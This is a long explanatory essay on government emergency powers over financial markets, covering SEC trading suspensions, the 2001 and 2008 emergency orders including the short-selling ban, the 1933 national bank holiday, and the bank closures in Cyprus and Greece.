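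The delisting rule openly links the SEC and Nasdaq. Nasdaq can now treat a suspension, which the SEC orders without a hearing, as a ground for delisting the company. It would be hard to prove from this that anyone set out to evade the ten-day limit, but the limit no longer works for a shareholder who wants to sell, whatever the exchanges' motives.

### What a company can appeal

A company that wants to challenge the suspension can petition the SEC, as Nano Magic did. The SEC has no deadline to answer and can decide without a hearing. In another case from the pandemic, it refused a penny-stock company's request to end a suspension. Commissioner Hester Peirce agreed with the refusal but wrote that suspended companies can go straight to a federal appeals court, according to Law360's *SEC's Peirce Says Trade Suspension Appeals Belong In Court*. Going straight to court would avoid a wait at the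 agency that can last four years. For a listed company, a win against the SEC would not by itself lift the exchange's halt.

QMMM's appeal to a Nasdaq hearings panel concerns the delisting. Even if the panel postpones the delisting, the halt continues while the company argues its case. Losing the appeal might help shareholders who want to sell, because Nasdaq says delisted shares may be eligible for over-the-counter trading. That trading would probably require a dealer willing to carry out the Rule 15c2-11 review.

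### What suspensions cost shareholders

Economists have measured the losses with event studies, which compare a share's return around an event with the return expected from the wider market's movements. The difference is called an abnormal return. Howe and Schlarbaum (1986), in *SEC Trading Suspensions*, found that suspensions coincided with substantial falls in value and that abnormal losses continued for a prolonged period after trading resumed. The continued losses are surprising because, if a market absorbs public news quickly, prices should adjust as soon as it reopens.

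*An Investigation of S. E. C. Trading Suspensions* found a significant loss over the suspension for both listed and over-the-counter shares. Prices tended to rebound on the second day of trading, but by much less than they had fallen. *The Effect of SEC-Ordered Suspensions on Returns, Volatility, and Trading Volume* (Ferris, Kumar and Wolfe, 1992) examined suspensions from 1963 to 1987 and also found a permanent loss of value, which varied with the reason the SEC gave.

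These losses overstate the harm that the SEC causes. Suppose promoters push a $2 share up to $10, the SEC suspends it, and it reopens at $1.50. An event study would record a fall of 85 per cent. But $8 of the $8.50 would have disappeared anyway once the promotion ended, so the suspension can account for at most 50 cents. A shareholder who bought at $2 before the promotion still loses those 50 cents despite having done nothing wrong. The 1959–79 study left open whether suspensions caused the losses at all. Ferris and colleagues found that the falls varied with the reason for the suspension, which suggests that part of each fall reflects news about the company.

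Other features of the research probably bias the estimates in the opposite direction. An event study needs a price after the suspension, so a share that never trades again has no return to measure, even though its owners may have lost everything. Many of the sampled suspensions also date from before 1978, when the SEC could renew an order for months, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a single ten-day suspension.

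Shareholders caught in a suspension have to seek compensation themselves, because the SEC cannot act as their lawyer. Investors in two of the 14 companies, Charming Medical and Smart Digital Group, have sued for securities fraud, according to Cooley, naming the companies' directors, officers, auditors and underwriters among the defendants. In the Charming Medical case, investors allege that the company failed to warn them that its shares were easy to manipulate and failed to dispel false rumours spread by scammers.

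## The SEC's emergency orders in 2001 and 2008

The ten-day suspension covers one security at a time, but Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act also gives the SEC two much wider powers. It can close every share market in the country for up to 90 days if the President does not disapprove, and in an emergency it can change or impose market rules for up to 30 days. The SEC appears never to have used the first power. It first used the emergency power after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in September 2008 it used it to ban short selling in nearly 800 financial stocks.

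### What the two powers allow

The current text in the U.S. Code sets these terms:

| | Closing the markets, section 12(k)(1)(B) | Emergency order, section 12(k)(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The SEC's opinion that the public interest and investor protection require it | A major disturbance that disrupts the markets or the processing of trades, or threatens to |
| President's role | Must tell the SEC that he does not disapprove before the closure takes effect; can end it later | None beforehand; can end it later |
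| Consultation | Treasury, Federal Reserve and CFTC, unless the emergency makes this impracticable | CFTC, if the order affects futures on securities |
| Longest duration | 90 calendar days | Ten business days, or 30 calendar days in total if the SEC finds that the emergency still exists |

The power to close markets is the more drastic of the two but has the looser trigger. The SEC needs only the same opinion that it would need to suspend trading in a single penny stock. The main safeguard is the President's role. Until 1990 a closure needed the President's "approval". The *Market Reform Act of 1990* instead requires the President to notify the SEC that he or she "does not disapprove". A closure still cannot begin until the President answers, so the new wording probably matters more politically, since a president can now let a closure go ahead without endorsing it.

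The President may not have to approve a trading suspension personally. The Justice Department's *Delegation of Authority to Approve Suspension of Securities Trading* (1982) concluded that he could delegate the decision to the Treasury Secretary. It suggested that Congress might have required presidential approval only because the SEC is independent, and the President might otherwise have had no say.

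After the 1987 crash, the SEC (1988) asked Congress for the power to close the markets for 24 hours on its own authority, and for two more 24-hour periods with the President's approval. This power would have been quicker to use than its existing one, and the closures much shorter. Congress gave the SEC the power to issue emergency orders, which it had requested in the same proposal, but closures could still last up to 90 days and were still subject to the President's check from the first day.

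The emergency power might let the SEC avoid that check. It allows the SEC to "suspend" any activity it regulates, which, read literally, could include trading itself, and the White House (1990) noted that the SEC would not have to consult the President first. A court would probably hold that the specific rule on closures prevails over the general emergency power, but the SEC has not tested this.

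### Who closes the markets in practice

The SEC came close to using the closing power in May 1940, as German armies advanced through France. The SEC (1940) prepared an order for Franklin Roosevelt's signature, dated 20 May, that would have stopped trading on every exchange until 31 May. It cited "present uncertainty regarding international affairs" and the danger of violent price swings. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Imperial SEC?*, the commissioners approved a resolution to close the markets but never issued it.

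In later crises the exchanges closed themselves. Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption* (2020) gives two examples, the four days after 11 September 2001 and two days after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The law firm notes that exchanges normally coordinate such closures with the SEC. But the 90-day limit and the President's check apply only to the SEC's orders, not to an exchange's own decision to close.

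On 20 October 1987 the check on closing the market was instead a telephone call from the White House. John Phelan, the head of the New York Stock Exchange, had rung to say that he had decided to close. Christopher Cox, then a White House lawyer and later the SEC's chairman, recalled in *Remarks at the SEC Historical Society Symposium* (2007) that Phelan's call interrupted an emergency meeting about the crash. Cox argued at the time that a closure would spread panic selling to other markets, shut out bargain hunters and leave the exchange to decide the price at which each share should reopen. The chief of staff, Howard Baker, asked what authority he had to insist, and Cox told him simply to say that the President didn't want the market to close. Baker rang the exchange, which stayed open, although Cox acknowledged that others had given Phelan the same advice.

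### After 11 September 2001

On the morning of the September 11 attacks, the exchanges decided not to open. The SEC's chairman was Harvey Pitt, who had defended the agency's repeatedly renewed trading suspensions before the Supreme Court in 1978. In *Statement by SEC Chairman Harvey L. Pitt* (2001), he described the closure as the markets' own decision and said that the SEC strongly supported it. That afternoon, the three main stock markets consulted the SEC and announced that they would stay closed the next day (CNNfn, *Wall Street to remain closed Wed*, 2001).

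The markets tested their systems that Saturday and reopened on Monday 17 September, according to the SEC's *Market Recovery Information* (2001). PBS NewsHour's *New York Stock Exchange Reopens to Sharp Losses* (2001) reported that the Dow fell 684 points that day, a loss of more than 7 per cent. This did not trigger the circuit breaker, which then required a fall of 10 per cent.

The SEC (2001) issued its first emergency order under section 12(k)(2) on 14 September, before trading resumed. The order relaxed rules instead of imposing them. It eased the usual limits on the timing and volume of share buybacks so that companies could add to the number of buyers when the market reopened. It also let brokers ignore the days the market was closed when they calculated how much capital they held.

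The SEC (2001) extended the order for another five business days, from 24 to 28 September. That used up the ten business days that the law then allowed, including extensions. On the last day, the SEC (2001) announced new relief on buybacks for 1 to 12 October under section 36 of the act, which gives it a general power to exempt people from its rules. It said that the new relief was "not an extension of the emergency orders".

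The House Committee on Financial Services' *Emergency Securities Response Act of 2001* (2001) described the same step as a way to extend the emergency relief beyond ten days, and commended the SEC for it. That description is more accurate, because the SEC had continued much the same relief under section 36 instead. The move was fairly harmless, however, because an exemption under that section can only relax a rule, so the SEC could not have used it to prolong a closure or a ban. The relief also ended on time, as the SEC's *Easing of Issuer Repurchase Restrictions to End; Will Not Be Renewed* (2001) had promised.

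Members of the committee had asked Pitt at a hearing on 26 September to request wider emergency powers, and he did. Their bill would have allowed emergency orders to last 30 business days, and up to 90 calendar days if the SEC found that the emergency still existed. The committee thought section 36 already gave the SEC enough authority to continue relief, but wanted to add flexibility. It also wanted the definition of an emergency to cover failures of transport and communications, which had hampered firms after the attacks even where prices were not the problem.

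The House of Representatives' *Emergency Securities Response Act* (2003) proposed the same time limits. When Congress changed the law in December 2004, it adopted the wider definition but kept the basic limit of ten business days. It allowed extensions to a total of 30 calendar days, a third of what the House had proposed. In 2008, that limit determined how long the SEC could ban short selling.

### The ban on short selling

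The SEC began in July 2008 by restricting "naked" short selling, in which a trader sells shares without first borrowing them and then fails to deliver them to the buyer. Its emergency order covered the shares of 19 financial firms and took effect on 21 July. On 29 July the SEC (2008) extended the order to 12 August, after consulting the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. It cited the Federal Reserve's continuing offer of emergency loans to the same firms as evidence that the emergency was not over. It promised to move next to ordinary rulemaking, with any new rule taking effect only after public comment.

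The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, and the SEC issued more emergency orders before it had made that rule. On 17 September it ordered stricter delivery requirements for all shares. After the market closed on 18 September, it banned short selling of any kind in financial stocks. Britain's regulator had announced a similar ban on 32 stocks that day. The SEC said its ban covered 799 stocks, but Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2013), in *Shackling Short Sellers*, counted 797 on the list.

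The 2008 ban on short sales exempted market makers. The New York Stock Exchange had not exempted them when it banned short sales in September 1931, and buyers drove prices up once they realised that few people could sell against them. In 2008 the SEC at first gave options dealers only one extra day to sell short, then exempted them for as long as the ban lasted. It added that dealers could not sell short to serve a customer they knew was betting against a protected firm. Boehmer and colleagues observe that this gave dealers a good reason not to find out whether their customers were making such bets.

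The SEC's original list lasted three days. On Sunday 21 September the SEC (2008) admitted that its criteria had left out some financial institutions, and told the exchanges to choose the stocks. It expected the exchanges to include banks, insurers, brokers, investment advisers and any company that owned one. The exchanges therefore added industrial companies with large finance businesses, including General Motors and General Electric, and the total rose to nearly 1,000. Companies could also ask to leave the list, and eight did. A few of the eight were brokers and asset managers, which may have worried about looking hypocritical because they earned money from short selling.

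The ban was due to end on 2 October, after ten business days. That day the SEC (2008) extended it until three business days after President George W. Bush signed the financial rescue bill then before Congress, or until 17 October if that came sooner. Bush signed the bill on 3 October, so the ban expired at 11:59 p.m. on 8 October, after 14 trading days. The 17 October deadline ensured that the ban would end within the 30-day limit even if the bill failed.

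The SEC gave a thin justification for the extension. It said that it had "carefully reevaluated" the markets and remained concerned about possible sudden price swings. The day before, the SEC (2008) had used almost the same words to extend its separate order on deliveries. The wording made little difference in the first week of October 2008, when few people would have denied that there was an emergency. But a finding that the SEC can copy from one order to another offers little protection when the emergency is in doubt. Its July extension gave outsiders something to check because it named the lending programme still open to the firms.

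### What the ban did to trading and prices

Economists had reasons to expect that removing short sellers would make trading conditions either better or worse. Short sellers tend to be well informed, so dealers risk losing money when they trade with them. In 1987 Diamond and Verrecchia predicted that dealers would offer everyone else better prices if short sellers had to leave the market. But short sellers also compete with dealers to supply shares, so removing them could make trading more expensive.

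Boehmer and colleagues tested this by pairing 727 banned stocks with stocks that the SEC never banned. The stocks in each pair traded on the same exchange and had similar market values and trading volumes. They then compared changes in the two groups between August and October 2008.

Short selling in large stocks covered by the ban fell by about 77 per cent. Trading conditions became much worse for all but the smallest quarter of the companies covered. The gap between buying and selling prices widened, individual trades moved prices further, and prices swung more during the day. This also hurt ordinary shareholders who wanted to sell their bank shares.

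The ban did not appear to raise share prices, although its effect was hard to isolate because news of the rescue plan arrived at the same time. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked separately at companies the exchanges added to the list later. Those companies' shares did not jump when the ban began to cover them, and they lagged behind the comparison stocks until it ended.

Both comparisons have flaws. The SEC had tried to ban short selling in every financial stock, so most of the comparison companies must have been in other industries, and the crisis itself could have caused some of the damage to trading in bank shares. The companies added later may also have been in unusual trouble, which would explain why their shares did badly. Still, a study of 30 countries by the economists Beber and Pagano, summarised by Boehmer and colleagues, reached similar conclusions. It found that bans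 on short selling went with wider gaps between buying and selling prices and had no detectable effect on share prices.

By December 2008 Cox had turned against the ban. He told Reuters that its costs appeared to outweigh its benefits and that, knowing what it now knew, the SEC would not do it again. In 1987 he had warned that closing the exchange would shut out bargain hunters. A ban on short selling can also keep buyers out, because every short seller must eventually buy the shares back.

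### From emergency order to permanent rule

The order of 17 September on failures to deliver lasted much longer than the ban. It penalised brokers who did not promptly buy or borrow shares that they had failed to deliver, and made it a fraud for sellers to lie about their ability to deliver. The SEC extended it to 17 October, the last of the 30 days. According to *Short sale update* (Sacks, 2009), the SEC issued four releases on 14 and 15 October that carried much of its September programme into ordinary regulation.

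| Emergency measure of September 2008 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Ban on short selling financial stocks | Expired on 8 October 2008 |
| Penalties for failing to deliver shares | Temporary Rule 204T in October 2008, then permanent Rule 204 in July 2009 |
| Ban on deceiving buyers or brokers about delivery | Final Rule 10b-21 in October 2008 |
| Weekly reports of short sales by large investment managers | Temporary Rule 10a-3T in October 2008, which lapsed in August 2009 |

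A critic could cite Rule 204T as evidence that the SEC made its emergency measures permanent by stealth. The statute exempts emergency orders from the usual duty to consult the public before making a rule. In July 2008 the SEC had promised to invite comments before any permanent rule took effect, but it then issued 204T as an "interim final" rule, which takes effect first and invites comments later. Brokers therefore followed the new delivery requirements without a break from September 2008, and had already paid to comply by the time the SEC considered the comments.

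The defence is that the 30-day limit gave the agency time to prepare a more formal measure, as the Supreme Court had said a short emergency power should. To make Rule 204 permanent, the SEC had to invite comments and give reasons that a court could review. The rule also enforced an obligation that sellers already had to their buyers. The SEC let some measures end. The ban, its most damaging measure, ended within three weeks, and the reporting rule lapsed the following summer.

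The permanent rule is therefore better described as a proper exit from emergency powers than as a hidden renewal of them. Rule 204T is harder to defend because the SEC did not consult the public before it took effect, yet it lasted more than nine months, over nine times the limit on an emergency order. A limit on emergency orders does little to protect the public's chance to comment if the agency can replace an expiring order with an interim rule.

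The SEC eventually restricted short selling again, but much more narrowly. Under Rule 201, which Shearman & Sterling date to February 2010, a 10 per cent fall from a share's previous daily close triggers a restriction on short sales of that share. If a share closes at $50 and drops to $45 the next day, short sellers can sell only above the highest price that any buyer is offering. Existing shareholders can still sell at that price, so they can sell before short sellers do. The restriction ends after the following trading day, and the SEC does not have to decide that there is an emergency.

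## The 1933 bank holiday: closing, sorting and reopening the banks

In March 1933 the federal government closed every bank in the United States, cutting people off from their accounts, which the SEC's emergency orders did not do. It planned to reopen the banks after four days, began to do so after a week, and left thousands closed or restricted for months. The panic still ended, but economists disagree about how much the closure itself contributed.

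### How Michigan's holiday spread the run

Bank failures were already common. The FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, counts 5,096 commercial banks that suspended business between 1930 and 1932. By January 1933 the large Detroit banks were losing $2.5 million to $3 million a week, according to *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (Awalt, 1969). Francis Awalt was then acting Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervises nationally chartered banks.

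The Union Guardian Trust Company, a Detroit bank, needed a loan from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal agency that lent to banks. The rescue plan required Henry Ford to let the new loan be repaid before his company's $7.5 million deposit. Ford refused on 13 February and said he would withdraw $25 million from another Detroit bank if the trust company did not open the next day. Awalt decided he could not let the city's two biggest national banks open and pay Ford ahead of their other depositors. At about 1 a.m. on 14 February, Governor William Comstock declared a bank holiday across Michigan. He set it for eight days, but the state extended it until the national holiday began.

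Awalt had opposed the holiday because he felt sure it would spread to other states, and it did. The *Federal Reserve Bulletin* (1933) reported that the closure stopped withdrawals in Michigan but increased the demand for currency in nearly every other part of the country, particularly around Cleveland and Chicago.

A depositor in Ohio who read the news learned that a governor could cut off access to her savings overnight. This gave her a reason to withdraw them first, even if she trusted her bank, much the same as the magnet effect in share trading. The economic historian Elmus Wicker argues in *The banking panic of 1933* that the holidays created a new worry for depositors. On top of wondering whether their bank was solvent, they now had to guess whether and when officials would shut every bank in the state.

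The governors of Ohio and Indiana publicly denied that they were planning holidays. Maryland's governor declared one on 25 February to stop withdrawals in Baltimore, and the demand for cash jumped again. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, gives weekly figures for currency in circulation:

| Week ending | Currency in circulation | Events that week |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | $5.47 billion | |
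| 15 February | $5.56 billion | Michigan closes its banks |
| 22 February | $5.70 billion | |
| 1 March | $6.43 billion | Maryland closes its banks |
| 8 March | $7.25 billion | National bank holiday begins |
| 15 March | $6.98 billion | First banks reopen |
| 22 March | $6.32 billion | |
| 29 March | $6.07 billion | |

Much of the strain fell on New York, where banks from the rest of the country kept deposits. These banks withdrew more than $750 million to pay their customers. On 3 March alone, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lost more than $200 million in gold, according to Awalt, and ended the day about $250 million short of the reserves it needed.

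The figures do not prove that the holidays caused the run, since rising withdrawals also led governors to close banks. In *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?*, Wigmore (1987) suggests instead that people rushed to get gold because they feared the new president would devalue the currency. But according to the Federal Reserve Board, gold coin and gold certificates made up only $300 million of the $1.63 billion in currency that the public and the banks demanded between 15 February and 4 March, so most people apparently wanted ordinary cash. The timing also fits the spread of closures, since three quarters of that demand came in the last week, when state after state was shutting its banks.

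By 4 March every state had closed or restricted its banks. Indiana avoided declaring a holiday by letting its banks limit withdrawals to a tenth of one per cent. The case for a national closure was that, unlike a closure in New York alone, it left no open bank for frightened depositors to run to. Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933* explains that George Harrison, who ran the New York Reserve Bank, at first resisted a New York closure because his bank would still have had to pay gold to foreigners and banks elsewhere could not function without the city.

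President Herbert Hoover would not order a national bank holiday unless Roosevelt agreed, partly because his lawyers doubted that he had the authority. Officials therefore spent the last night of Hoover's term persuading governors, one at a time, to declare state bank holidays. When Pennsylvania's governor didn't answer his telephone or his door, they sent a fire engine to wake him.

### What the proclamation stopped

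Roosevelt (1933) declared a national bank holiday in *Proclamation 2039*, issued at 1 a.m. on Monday 6 March, less than two days after he took office. The holiday was to last through Thursday 9 March. Banks could not pay out deposits, make loans, deal in foreign exchange, send money abroad "or transact any other banking business whatsoever". The order covered savings banks, credit unions and the Federal Reserve Banks. Anyone who deliberately broke it faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to ten years in prison, or both.

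In earlier panics, banks had stopped exchanging deposits for cash, but Silber notes that the whole payments system had never stopped before. The proclamation therefore let the Treasury secretary, with the President's approval, make three kinds of exception. He could allow any bank to carry out any of its usual functions, let banks issue certificates backed by their assets as a substitute for cash, and authorise special accounts for new deposits. Customers could withdraw these new deposits at any time because the bank had to hold the money separately, as cash, as a deposit at a Reserve Bank or in government bonds. A shopkeeper who put $50 into such an account on Tuesday could take it out on Wednesday, even while $500 deposited in February stayed frozen.

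The Treasury quickly used its discretion to let customers open their safe deposit boxes and let savings banks pay out up to $10 for urgent personal needs, according to Financial History (2023), a museum magazine. Banks could also do any business that was essential to their communities. Most people's main difficulty was cashing their pay cheques, and shops extended credit. In the Bronx, 28 traffic offenders chose to spend a day in jail rather than pay $2 to $5 in cash.

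The four-day term gave officials a deadline, which they needed because they had little planned. Walter Wyatt, the Federal Reserve Board's chief lawyer, later said that the new administration "apparently had no plans about the banking system" (quoted in Dighe, *Saving Private Capitalism*). Staff finished a bill on Wednesday afternoon, and Congress, which Roosevelt had called to meet on Thursday, passed it that day as the Emergency Banking Act. The deadline had produced a law on time, but nobody had yet decided which banks could safely open, and that night Roosevelt extended the holiday with no end date.

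### Deciding which banks were sound

On the afternoon of Roosevelt's inauguration, Ogden Mills, Hoover's Treasury secretary, dictated the plan for sorting the banks into three classes. Class A banks had enough cash and liquid assets to meet every demand, and would open first. Class B banks needed new capital or other support. Class C banks could open only after a reorganisation, if at all.

Early on 8 March, Awalt telegraphed the twelve chief national bank examiners and asked them to assign every national bank in their districts to a group by 6 p.m. that day. A lawyer stayed up all night putting coloured pins in a map to check that each part of the country would have open banks. Roosevelt liked the map, but it showed that too few banks were ready to keep the country running.

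On 9 March Awalt told a Senate committee that about 2,600 of the 5,938 national banks could open without the new law and about 5,300 with it. The law let the Federal Reserve Banks issue new currency against a much wider range of a bank's assets, and let the RFC buy shares in banks that were short of capital, so officials could approve banks that were solvent but had few assets they could sell quickly. It did not make the banks' loans more likely to be repaid, so whether a bank was safe to open depended partly on how much help the government was prepared to give it.

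Officials had about five days to review nearly 7,000 banks. Examiners normally visited twice a year, and a report from the previous summer could be badly out of date. Officials mostly read old reports and telephoned people who knew the banks. The historian Robert Fuller calls the whole process a "grand charade". The head of the Philadelphia Reserve Bank had 800 reports to get through in a weekend. According to Dighe, he instead sat down with the president of a large local bank and listed the banks they both thought were sound.

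The early results looked better than the method used to sort the banks. By 31 May, 91 banks that had reopened fully had suspended business again or gone back to restrictions, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Banks reopened, suspended, placed in liquidation or on a restricted basis, etc* (1933). They held $84 million in deposits, a tiny share of the total. Only eight belonged to the Federal Reserve System, whose members needed a federal licence, and state officials had licensed the other 83.

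This is weak evidence that the officials judged the banks correctly, because a bank with bad loans can stay open if its depositors stay calm and the government supplies money. Wyatt admitted that some insolvent banks had opened and needed rescuing. That September the RFC's chairman, Jesse Jones, told a bankers' convention that "half the banks represented in this room are insolvent". The RFC eventually put $1.17 billion into 6,105 banks.

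### Licences, staggered openings and a broadcast

Roosevelt's order of 10 March set out who would issue the licences. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis passed the order on to local banks in *Banking Holiday of 1933* (1933). The Treasury secretary, William Woodin, would license national banks and state-chartered members of the Federal Reserve System. Those banks had to apply through their regional Reserve Bank. State officials would decide for the roughly 11,000 other banks, because federal officials had little information about them.

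Woodin and Awalt insisted that each Reserve Bank recommend the banks that would open in its district. Awalt thought the recommendation mattered because a Reserve Bank that had called a bank fit to open could hardly refuse to lend to it during a run. The Federal Reserve Board objected because it did not want the Reserve Banks to share the responsibility, but the Treasury got its way.

Banks in the twelve cities with a Reserve Bank could open on Monday 13 March. Banks in about 250 cities with a clearing house, where local banks settled payments with one another, could open on Tuesday, and banks everywhere else from Wednesday. The strongest banks would open first, so depositors elsewhere would see customers getting their money. The timetable also gave officials a few more days to finish the lists.

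A staggered opening could easily have caused a new panic, because customers of a bank that stayed shut on Monday might assume it had failed. Roosevelt addressed this in his first radio "fireside chat" on Sunday evening, to an estimated 60 million listeners. He explained that a bank opening later might be just as sound, and that officials hadn't finished checking. He also said new currency was on its way to every part of the country, and money was safer in a reopened bank "than under the mattress". The government never published its classification of individual banks, for fear of frightening the customers of those below Class A.

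Roosevelt had read the speech to Awalt and two other officials the day before. Awalt warned him that, because of the hurry, a few of the banks that opened might not be sound. Roosevelt replied that they were going to "open only sound banks", and Awalt said no more.

### The banks that stayed shut

The first round was over by 15 March. Dighe gives these approximate shares of all American banks:

| Group | Share of banks | What customers could do |
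|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50%, with about 90% of bank assets | Use their accounts normally, except to withdraw gold or hoard cash |
| Doubtful, but able to open in part | 25% | Withdraw limited amounts |
| Doubtful, and in need of reorganisation | 20% | Wait |
| Failed | 5%, or 1,070 banks | Claim a share of whatever the bank's assets fetched |

By 29 March, officials had licensed about 12,800 of 18,000 banks to open without restrictions. The remaining 5,200 were mostly small. Among banks in the Federal Reserve System, those with licences held about 90 per cent of the deposits, but many small communities had no bank for months.

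Dighe reports that of the 1,417 Federal Reserve member banks still shut on 16 March, only 303 ended in receivership or liquidation. Most of the others reopened after raising capital or under new charters, but their customers could wait a long time. According to AP's *63 National Banks Reopened in Month*, 280 national banks still had no licence at the end of February 1934. One of them, in Lansing, Michigan, had $11.8 million in frozen deposits and $399,000 that customers could use. Michigan had announced an eight-day closure, but for this bank's customers it had lasted more than a year.

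The FDIC estimates that depositors lost $540 million in the 4,000 banks that suspended business during 1933, about 15 cents for every dollar in those banks. The total covers the whole year and includes banks that later reopened, so it doesn't measure what depositors lost because of the holiday. Most of the losses probably came from loans that had gone bad before the banks closed. The holiday did affect which depositors could get their money out, because without it the first people in the queue would have taken everything and left the losses to the rest, as Ford had threatened to do in Detroit.

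### The money comes back

On 13 March people queued to put money into the banks. Currency in circulation had risen by $1.78 billion between 8 February and 8 March. By 29 March about two thirds of that, $1.18 billion, had come back. Aircraft had carried new currency to the Reserve Banks, but the banks hardly needed it.

Fear of exposure, as well as confidence, led people to return their money. The Federal Reserve Board counted $1.225 billion returned to the Reserve Banks between 4 March and 5 April, of which $645 million was gold coin or gold certificates. On 8 March the Board had asked the Reserve Banks to list people who had recently withdrawn gold and not brought it back. Newspapers reported that it would publish the names, and people began returning their gold while the banks were still officially closed. The other $580 million is better evidence that the public trusted the banks again,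 because nobody was threatening to expose people who held ordinary banknotes, although some of it was spare cash that banks had stored in their own vaults.

The New York Stock Exchange had also closed for the holiday. When it reopened on 15 March, the Dow Jones index was 15.34 per cent above its close on 3 March, the largest rise ever recorded in one trading day. Silber tested whether chance could easily explain such a gain over a break that would normally have contained eight trading days. The index typically moved by about 2.48 per cent a day that winter, which implies a typical move of about 7 per cent over eight days (2.48 × √8). The actual rise was about twice that on the scale Silber used, which is statistically significant.

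The test shows that something pleased investors, but not what it was. The press also credited Roosevelt's plan to cut veterans' benefits and federal salaries. The economists Temin and Wigmore attribute the market's recovery in 1933 to the falling value of the dollar, and write that markets were quiet during the first month. Silber points out that they overlooked the jump on 15 March.

### Did a pause or a guarantee end the run?

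Silber argues that the run ended because the government had in effect guaranteed every deposit in the reopened banks. He writes that only "the financially naive" could have believed that officials had examined thousands of banks in a week, so people who understood banking needed a better reason to leave their money in the banks.

Before March 1933 a Reserve Bank needed gold worth 40 per cent of the notes it issued. The new law allowed emergency notes with no gold behind them, so the Federal Reserve could print as many as a reopened bank's customers asked for. But each Reserve Bank could still refuse to lend if it thought the bank's assets too risky. On 11 March Woodin sent the New York Reserve Bank a telegram in which Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover any losses on these emergency loans. With that promise, even a cautious Reserve Bank could lend freely.

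The telegram cannot explain the queues on Monday morning, because the public did not know about it. Silber relies instead on newspaper reports. On 11 March the *New York Times* ran the headline "Deposit Guarantee Seen in Bank Law". Two days later it reported that some bankers thought the government had guaranteed deposits "not officially but morally". Silber accepts that most Americans did not read the *Times*. He argues that bankers and journalists understood the guarantee and had no reason to contradict the President, while everyone else trusted what they heard on the radio.

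This fits Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs, in which a guarantee that depositors believe costs nothing because nobody needs to use it. It also helps explain why Michigan's holiday failed. Michigan closed its banks without a credible plan to back them when they reopened, and people in other states concluded that their own banks might close too. Silber also gives the closure some credit, because it replaced a patchwork of state restrictions with a single policy and made the federal government responsible for the result.

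Dighe thinks Silber dismisses the review of the banks too quickly. Depositors feared that their banks had lost their money, and a promise to print more notes would not obviously have eased that fear. Depositors may well have been naive about what examiners could do in a week, and even the *Wall Street Journal* and *Business Week* did not question the review. The review could therefore have restored confidence even though it was rushed and unreliable.

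Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2021), in *The Logic and Legitimacy of Bank Supervision*, make a stronger case for the sorting. Supervisors had known about many troubled banks for years but could not close them. In March 1933 they could, and keeping some banks shut made it believable that the others were sound. The argument holds even if the examinations were inaccurate, as long as the public could see that officials were willing to keep banks closed. Sorting also made a guarantee cheaper, because the government did not have to cover the worst banks.

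The closure, the law, the sorting and the broadcast all came within eight days, so no comparison within the United States can separate their effects. Two European closures provide a rough test, because their governments could not offer the kind of guarantee Silber describes.

### Cyprus in 2013 and Greece in 2015

Cyprus closed its banks in mid-March 2013 while it negotiated a rescue with the other eurozone countries. The first plan would have taken 6.75 per cent of deposits under €100,000, which were supposed to be insured, and 9.9 per cent of larger ones. Parliament rejected it. The final plan spared insured deposits but imposed heavy losses on larger deposits at the country's two biggest banks. When the banks reopened on 28 March, after almost two weeks, customers could withdraw up to €300 a day. The government lifted the last limits within the country in May 2014 and those on sending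 money abroad in April 2015.

Greece closed its banks on 29 June 2015, after the European Central Bank refused to raise the ceiling on emergency lending to them. Customers could withdraw €60 a day from cash machines. The banks reopened three weeks later, on 20 July, but a limit of €420 a week replaced the daily one, and restrictions on transfers abroad continued. The government removed the last limits on cash withdrawals in October 2018 and the remaining controls in September 2019, more than four years after the banks had closed.

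Both cases fit Silber's argument. Neither government could print euros, and both were short of money, so a promise to pay every depositor in full would have convinced few people. The first Cypriot plan made matters worse by showing that even insured savings might not be safe. In Greece, many depositors feared that the country would leave the euro and convert their savings into a weaker currency. A guarantee to repay them in the new currency would not have helped.

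Cyprus and Greece are also evidence that sorting the banks is not enough. Cyprus broke up its second-largest bank and recapitalised the largest. Greece's main banks went through a detailed review in 2015, with far more time and better data than Awalt had, and raised new capital by the end of that year. Both countries still kept their controls for years. This does not prove that depositors would have run if the controls had been lifted sooner, because cautious officials may have kept them longer than necessary.

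The American reopening was also less complete than a comparison with these two cases suggests. Under the order of 10 March, banks could not pay out gold, and could sell foreign currency only for ordinary business, travel and similar needs. The government let people withdraw dollars but not gold because the Federal Reserve could print only dollars. All three governments kept restricting the kind of withdrawal they could not pay for, so a Greek who wanted to move euros to Germany in 2016 was in a similar position to an American who wanted gold in 1933. The gold restriction gives Wigmore's account more weight than Silber allows, since a guarantee payable in dollars might not have held if depositors could still have demanded gold.

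### Whether licensing favoured some banks

A licence could decide whether a bank survived, and officials issued licences without published standards or any procedure for appeal. Banks put enormous political pressure on the officials, according to a contemporary report that Dighe cites, and the officials responded by making themselves hard to reach. Financial History says persuasive arguments from local politicians helped some banks reopen, but Awalt, who ran the process, wrote that he knew of no bank that opened because of political pressure.

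The best-documented dispute concerned the Bank of America in California, which had 410 branches and a million depositors. John Calkins, the head of the San Francisco Reserve Bank, wanted to keep it shut. He cited a July 1932 report in which an examiner warned that the bank would be in danger if economic conditions and its management stayed the same. Awalt had a later report that showed the bank was solvent. Woodin asked Calkins by telephone whether he would take responsibility for keeping it closed. Calkins said no, and Woodin told him the bank would open. In Awalt's version, Calkins held out until 2 a.m. and then agreed to recommend the licence.

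California's two senators sat outside Woodin's office that evening. A history of the bank later claimed that the Hearst newspaper group had intervened on its behalf, which Awalt denied. He had a plausible reason of his own for wanting the bank open, since he believed that closing it would be disastrous for the economy from Chicago to the Pacific. That reason depended on the bank's size, so a small bank in the same financial condition could not have made the same case.

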